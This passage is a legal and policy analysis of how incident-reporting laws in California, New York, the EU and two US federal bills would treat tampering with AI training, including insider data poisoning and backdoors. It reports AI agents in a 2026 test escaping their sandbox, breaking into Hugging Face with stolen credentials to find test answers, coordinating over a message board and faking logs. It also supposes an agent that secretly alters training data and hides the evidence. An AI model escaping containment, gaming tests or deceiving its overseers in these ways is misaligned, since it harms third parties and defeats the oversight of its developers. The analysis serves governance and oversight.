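OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It lists training data, model weights and customer data among the company's critical assets. OpenAI says it screens and trains staff and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and logs access to model weights in detail. It gives multi-party approval as an example of how it controls that access. The list of security measures, which is not exhaustive, does not include the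 Code's specific measure of checking training data for tampering. In Case C, the insider could add poisoned examples without directly accessing the weights, so the approval rule might not apply.

OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. After an AI safety incident, it commits to investigate the cause and scope, and to analyze whether the law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". It does not promise to tell anyone about tampering that is not legally reportable. Its rule on updating model reports mentions serious incidents as an example but not near misses, although the Code includes both.

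Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. Anthropic says it covers the protection of model weights, the company's response to safety incidents, and the risk of sabotage by AI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is separate and remains voluntary. OpenAI likewise keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Because the documents are separate, a company that breaks a promise in its voluntary policy does not automatically violate its duty to comply with the framework the law requires. A false statement about a voluntary promise could still violate the ban on misleading people about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

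In May 2025, Anthropic amended its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy so that one of its main security standards excluded sophisticated insiders. The amended wording, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, still promised controls against "basic insider risk", but the standard was judged by how well it prevented the theft of weights, which is a different problem from tampering. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy's third version requires protection against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic also publishes reports on the risk that its most capable models will commit sabotage. These are relevant to Case D, but they assess a model's general risk and need not describe every incident.

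According to Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments, the company's staff can report urgent incidents to Anthropic through an emergency alert system, and possible violations of its safety commitments through an anonymous channel.

The emphasis on theft is common in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and describes their shared security element as preventing "model weight access by unauthorized actors". An engineer who damages weights they are authorized to use does not fit that description well.

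### Case C after the backdoor is found

In Case C, the first relevant duties apply before anybody knows about the tampering. When the insider adds the poisoned examples, the company should already be following its framework's promises about unreleased weights, and in the EU it should have adequate cybersecurity. If it finds the examples on 1 March and nobody has used the trigger, it has no incident to report in California or New York. Suppose the narrow reading of the Code is also right, so that no incident report is due in the EU either. The company's remaining duties would then look like this:

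| Duty | When it applies | What the company must write | Who outside the company learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow its own framework | Immediately | Whatever its incident procedures require | Possibly nobody |
| Avoid misleading statements | Whenever it comments on the risk | Nothing, if it stays silent | Possibly nobody |
| Update the EU model report | Within a reasonable time | A revised justification and the reason for the change | The AI Office |
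| Summarize risk from internal use | At the next scheduled date | A summary of any assessment, if its staff used the model | The two state offices |
| Publish a transparency report | When it releases a new or substantially modified model | The results of its risk assessments for that model | The public, but not necessarily about the backdoor |

The company might argue that it need not make the EU update because a withdrawn model no longer poses a risk that it has to justify. That argument would not help for long if the company wanted to repair the model and sell it again, because the Code requires a company that deliberately changes a model to complete any resulting update to the model report before putting the changed version on the market. If the company treated the replacement as a new model, it would need a new report, and the backdoor would be relevant information about a similar model.

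The company could also decide that the backdoor was too minor to undermine its original justification. For example, a trigger that produces gibberish might not require an update. Signatories must be able to show the AI Office their key decisions about systemic risk if it asks. An official could therefore examine that judgment later, but only if something prompted the request.

California and New York might receive even less. If nobody inside the company used the model, neither state necessarily gets a summary that mentions it. A large developer in New York must name a contact for inquiries from the state's AI office, but the office would need some reason to inquire. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices while officials verify their claims.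 It concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In Case C, for example, the state could read an accurate framework and an honest transparency report without learning that an insider had got past the company's controls.

The colleague who found the poisoned examples is best placed to tell the state and could do so instead, but may have no clear whistleblower protection in California. The colleague may not be a covered employee, and once the company has withdrawn the model, there may no longer be a substantial danger to report. If the company also followed its framework and misled nobody, it may be hard to identify a violation of the law.

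## California's 2026 test and wordings without an injury condition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. California concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The episode is the closest thing to a precedent for tampering without injury, because it was a serious security failure that physically hurt no one, although nobody had tampered with a training run. It also strengthened calls for a wider duty to report, which two bills in Congress include.

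### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a computer that could connect to the internet. They concluded that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

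Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Pho's article in Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, adds findings from METR's outside investigation, published in late August. About 1,200 agents found the message board that agents were using to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs, much as the agent does in Case D. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it allowed the investigators to examine only activity from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

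### The state's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's position at a legislative hearing on 10 August, saying that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement, as quoted in the article, specifies which condition the hack failed to meet.

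Three of the four categories of critical safety incident probably did not apply because nobody died or was injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category, deception, requires no harm, and it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. KQED therefore goes too far in reporting that the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

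Arnold and Llerena noted in their July analysis of the hack that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings about the faked logs showed at the end of August that they had, so the evidence of deception is now stronger than it was when Snow gave the state's answer. The main obstacle is probably the last element of the category, which requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

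Snow's statement has little formal weight, because it doesn't bind a court and Attorney General Rob Bonta enforces SB 53. But Snow's office receives the reports, so a company's lawyers would take its view seriously. Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing as Snow that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

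The agents did not modify anyone's weights, so the state had no reason to interpret the weights category. Its answer still makes it easier for a company to stay silent in Cases A, B and C. If breaking into another company's servers does not require a report, a company would feel safe not reporting a backdoor that nobody used.

The answer is less helpful in Case D, where the agent hides its changes during ordinary work and attacks nobody outside the company. The evaluation exclusion cannot apply to ordinary work, so if the state thought the Hugging Face hack fell within that exclusion, Case D could still be reportable. If the state instead thought the hack did not demonstrate enough catastrophic risk, an agent that quietly changes some training data might also fail that test.

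### Calls to amend SB 53

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but that more work remained. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the hack in several ways. That is plausible, since the agents got past controls meant to contain them, but OpenAI would still have had to find that the incident increased the risk of a critical harm.

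Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations are one way to update it, and the Governor of California (2025) listed them among the law's main features when he signed it.

On 21 August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, also called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to be required to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

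Monitoring of this kind would be most useful in Case D, where a model does the tampering. Better security might prevent Cases A and C, where insiders tamper with the code or the fine-tuning data. But the request, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, would not remove the injury condition, so a company could detect sabotage through the required monitoring and still not have to tell the state.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed, as reported by Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order also convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The resulting plan came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced its main recommendations:

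- the state would set baseline safety standards, and independent organizations would test and verify companies' work at every stage, including training;
- companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident;
- companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

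The announcement does not specify which additional incidents companies would have to report, so it is unclear whether an unused backdoor would be one of them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the plan's approach to incident reporting "very close to what I would've recommended", but warned that a lot depends on the details of the legislation. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), which collects mostly favourable reactions.

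Independent verification could matter as much as the incident rules. A verifier with access to a company during training might learn that an employee had corrupted a run, even if the company had no duty to report it. Whether the state found out would depend on what the verifier must report.

All of this requires legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January on a package that includes "full incident reporting". AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting. As of early December 2026, SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident had not changed since California applied it to the hack.

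The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. Arnold and Llerena identify it as Senate Bill 315 and report that it defines a critical safety incident identically to the laws in California and New York. Illinois therefore adds another office that might receive a report but no new kind of reportable tampering, and the four cases have the same outcomes as in California.

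### Two bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. Both bills would require reports to the Department of Commerce, including reports of some tampering that has not injured anyone.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
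| Tampering with weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Unauthorized access, or evidence of exfiltration or "material" compromise |
| Misbehaviour by a model | Loss of control, or deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Signs that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive operators or bypass safeguards |
| Near misses | No separate category | Some of those that only luck prevented |
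| Normal deadline | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $2 million |

Under both bills, each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, so a company that failed to report for a month could face a much larger penalty than in California.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on incident reporting, which would make the differences between California's and New York's rules largely irrelevant. Even without an override, a federal law could simplify reporting in California, because the Legislature authorized the Office of Emergency Services to recognize federal reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter.

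### The FRONTIER Act: California's words without the injury

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of "the model weights of a frontier model" as its first category of critical safety incident. It omits California's condition about death or bodily injury from this category and from loss of control. The weights category is roughly what California's legislators were considering in July 2025.

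The change matters most in Case C, where an insider hides a backdoor in a model that the company then releases. If adding poisoned examples counts as modifying the weights, a company that found them on 1 March would have to report by 4 March. The bill also requires an alert to law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so a dangerous backdoor in a widely used model could require an alert by 2 March. California's equivalent requirement cannot apply to tampering with weights until somebody has been injured.

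For unfinished models, however, the FRONTIER Act is weaker than SB 53. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that "intends to use" enough computing power, which is the best evidence that the law covers models still in training. The FRONTIER Act omits those words. It also defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and every frontier model must be a foundation model. The drafters probably added this phrase to show that Congress has the power to regulate these models. But the company in Case A could argue that its half-trained model falls outside the definition because nobody outside the company had access to it and the company never used it for anything.

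The company could make the same argument in Case B, though its testers had used the model. An official could reply that the bill elsewhere prohibits large developers from developing a frontier model without registering, so it evidently regulates models before release. The dispute is similar to the one in California, but the company has a stronger argument here.

Poisoned data is a bigger problem because the bill defines a model weight as California does, which leaves the same doubt about whether poisoning the data modifies the weights. If "modification" means only a direct change to the weights, Case B isn't reportable even if the model is covered, and Case C may not be reportable either.

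Removing the injury condition makes that restrictive interpretation more attractive. In California, treating every unwelcome influence on the weights as a modification does little damage, because almost none of them will injure anyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, this broad interpretation could require a report within 72 hours whenever a developer found that spam had affected its model. Officials and courts would have a good reason to reject it, and in doing so they might also exclude deliberate poisoning.

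Case D is simpler. An agent that changes training data without permission and hides the evidence has arguably escaped its developer's control, and the company would not have to show deception or increased catastrophic risk. The bill does not define loss of control, so the company could still argue that it was able to stop the agent at any time. On the earlier timeline, the report would be due on 4 April if the altered logs alone supported a reasonable belief that the company had lost control, or on 23 April if that belief became reasonable only when the team was confident of the concealment. The Hugging Face hack would be an even clearer case, since the agents left the environment meant to contain them.

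### The AI Incident Reporting Act: compromised weights and lucky escapes

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has no fixed computing threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to cover, with particular attention to what the models can do. The definition of a covered developer includes anyone who "develops or trains" a covered model, so the Secretary could include models still in training but wouldn't have to.

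Developers would have to report evidence that "model weights have been exfiltrated or materially compromised". The bill doesn't define "compromised". In computer security, the word can mean that information has leaked or that someone has corrupted a system. The first meaning fits the surrounding words better, because they concern access and theft. It also fits the bill's definition of weights as values sufficient to reproduce a model or put it to use, since a thief would want those. But if "compromised" meant only "leaked", it would add very little to "exfiltrated".

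If "compromise" includes corruption, it suits data poisoning better than "modification" does, because it describes the condition of the weights rather than the attacker's method. A model with a dangerous backdoor has compromised weights whether the attacker edited a checkpoint, added examples to the fine-tuning data or posted text on a website. "Materially" would exclude the small effects of ordinary spam. On this reading, Case C would be reportable by 8 March. Cases A and B would also be reportable if the Secretary's rules covered unfinished models, although a report about a deleted model might not be worth an official's time.

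The bill also covers near misses. A company must report if one of the listed incidents or harms was reasonably likely to occur, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was prevented only by something unrelated to the company's own safeguards, such as a third party's conduct or a user's lack of ability or intent.

This distinguishes Case B from Case C. In Case B, the company's testers found the backdoor before release, so its safeguards worked and the provision doesn't apply. In Case C, the model was on the market for weeks and the backdoor did no harm because nobody used the trigger, which looks like luck. The company could point out that an employee eventually noticed the poisoned examples, but that protected nobody during those weeks. The condition that serious harm must have been reasonably likely is harder to meet. If only the insider knew the trigger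 and had no plan to use it, the company might fairly conclude that serious harm was not reasonably likely.

A backdoor could also be reportable if its trigger made the model help people make biological or chemical weapons on a dangerous scale. The bill covers capabilities that could provide such help, whether or not anyone has used them, and the trigger might reveal one.

Case D fairly clearly fits the provision on model behaviour. Editing logs to hide an unauthorized change is a clear sign of an attempt to evade oversight, and the exception for behaviour elicited solely by an evaluation does not apply to ordinary work. The company would have until 8 April to report if the altered logs were enough for a reasonable belief, and until 27 April if it needed the team's later findings.

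### What reports of harmless tampering could achieve

The main argument for removing the injury condition is early warning. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, compares AI safety with national security, where "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do about it". Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies report only incidents involving mass casualties or enormous damage, governments will mostly learn what they already know. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even without harm, and suggest covering other information that reveals a failure of safety or security. They do not discuss tampering, but Case C is a good example of such a failure.

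A duty to report would also treat companies more evenly. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack led California's Attorney General to investigate the company and members of Congress to demand records. A company that kept a similar incident secret would have avoided both. Arnold and Llerena make this point about voluntary disclosure in general. KQED noted in July that other developers' silence did not prove that nothing had happened to them. Within days, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

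Reports could also help other companies defend themselves. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, since the same software flaw may affect many of them. In Case B, the developer removes the poisoned documents from its own data, but other developers may collect the same web pages the following week. If the report included the pages' addresses, those developers could check for them. The office that receives the report would have to be able to pass the information on quickly. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting what agencies may share about companies' internal use of models.

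Comparing reports might also expose attackers who try more than once. Suppose a worker at a data supplier hides the same odd trigger phrase in fine-tuning examples for three developers. Each developer finds a few strange examples and assumes somebody made a mistake. An office that received all three reports could see that the phrase was the same. For this purpose, the contents of the report matter as much as the duty to file it. Moran's bill requires companies to include any known or suspected "threat actor" and method of attack. The FRONTIER Act requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and some other basic information, unless the Department of Commerce adds more by regulation.

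Reporting suspected attackers can harm innocent people, because sabotage and ordinary bugs can look alike. An engineer in Case A whom the company wrongly suspected could end up in a government file that other agencies can read. As written, the FRONTIER Act would let a company describe the method first and name a person only in an amended report, once the evidence was strong. Moran's bill would require each report to include any suspect the company already has.

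### Too many reports, unclear thresholds and leaks

California's Office of Emergency Services remarked that SB 53 should not cover every cybersecurity incident, which reflects a reasonable concern about the volume of reports. The trade groups that opposed the July 2025 draft also wanted the state to concentrate on actual harm. Arnold and Llerena reply that the reports are short and inexpensive, so the law can require more of them. They would allow slower deadlines for most incidents and let companies combine and anonymize some reports. Ziosi and colleagues also count how to sort through incident information among the design choices that California still has to make.

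That reply is less convincing when the wording covers trivial events. Under the FRONTIER Act, an engineer who opened a folder of checkpoints without permission out of curiosity would have caused a critical safety incident, and the company would have 72 hours to report it. A large developer might have many such events in a year. Moran's bill has much the same problem, because the word "materially" applies only to compromised weights, not to unauthorized access. Requiring unauthorized access to be material too would remove most of these reports.

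The objection that the thresholds would be unclear is harder to answer. An injury is usually easy to recognize, but lawyers can argue at length over what counts as a "loss of control" or a "material" compromise. With daily penalties, a wrong answer could be expensive. Arnold and Llerena accept that existing laws rely too heavily on terms that are difficult to apply, and propose giving an agency limited power to refine those terms by regulation. Moran's bill follows that approach and directs the Secretary to describe the reportable information clearly and to avoid unnecessary ambiguity, duplication and burden. However, regulations take time, and companies would have to make their first decisions without examples to follow.

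Darren Kimura, the chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes OpenAI wanted could create a "moat" that protects established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. This argument is strongest against continuous monitoring. A short report after a company has found tampering would cost much less, though a small developer would still need someone to decide whether a report was due. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they gave OpenAI an advantage.

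Leaks are more dangerous with tampering than with most incidents. A report on Case C would reveal that the company's data checks had failed, and it might include the trigger. If it did, and copies of the model were still running, anyone who obtained the report could use the backdoor. Arnold and Llerena agree that worries about dangerous information and trade secrets are real, and want clear confidentiality rules.

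Existing and proposed laws give reports some protection from disclosure. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and California's Office of Emergency Services may not include anything in its yearly summary that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials who need the information, but it also lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, so dozens of offices could eventually hold copies. Moran's bill exempts reports from disclosure under federal, state and local law, but it requires the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of any report that involves an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. A sensible rule would let companies leave the trigger out of the first report and give it to officials separately.

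Removing the injury condition would improve confidentiality in California, because the public-records exemption would then clearly cover a report of an unused backdoor, which it may not do now.

Companies might also investigate less if every discovery could lead to a penalty. Moran's bill therefore prevents courts and agencies from using a report against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still act to prevent a danger, and the company would remain liable if they established its fault from other evidence. The protection makes careless security harder to punish, but it seems worthwhile for tampering that has hurt nobody, because the government would otherwise probably never have heard of the incident.

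### Wording that names the data and code

Neither federal bill mentions unauthorized changes to training data or code. Both focus on the weights, so it is debatable whether they cover an attacker who changes the weights indirectly. New York's June 2025 text largely avoided this problem by covering critical failures of the controls on who could modify a model, but the final act dropped that approach.

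A more direct provision could cover any unauthorized change to a model's weights, training data or training code that could materially increase the danger the model poses. It would cover Case C if the trigger caused dangerous behavior, and there would be no need to settle whether fine-tuning data "modifies" weights. It would probably exclude Case A, where the ruined model never leaves the company. It would also need to state that it applies from the start of a planned training run, since an attacker can plant a backdoor long before the model passes 10^26 operations.

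Case B would still be difficult because the outsider needs nobody's permission to post text on a public website, and the developer's crawler adds that text to the training data. A provision aimed at this attack would have to refer to material planted to manipulate a model, so the developer would have to judge a stranger's intentions, often from the text alone. A hidden instruction repeated across 250 unrelated websites would be strong evidence of an attack, but a single strange page would not. A periodic summary listing suspicious pages might be more useful than a separate report on each one, as long as urgent threats could be reported sooner.
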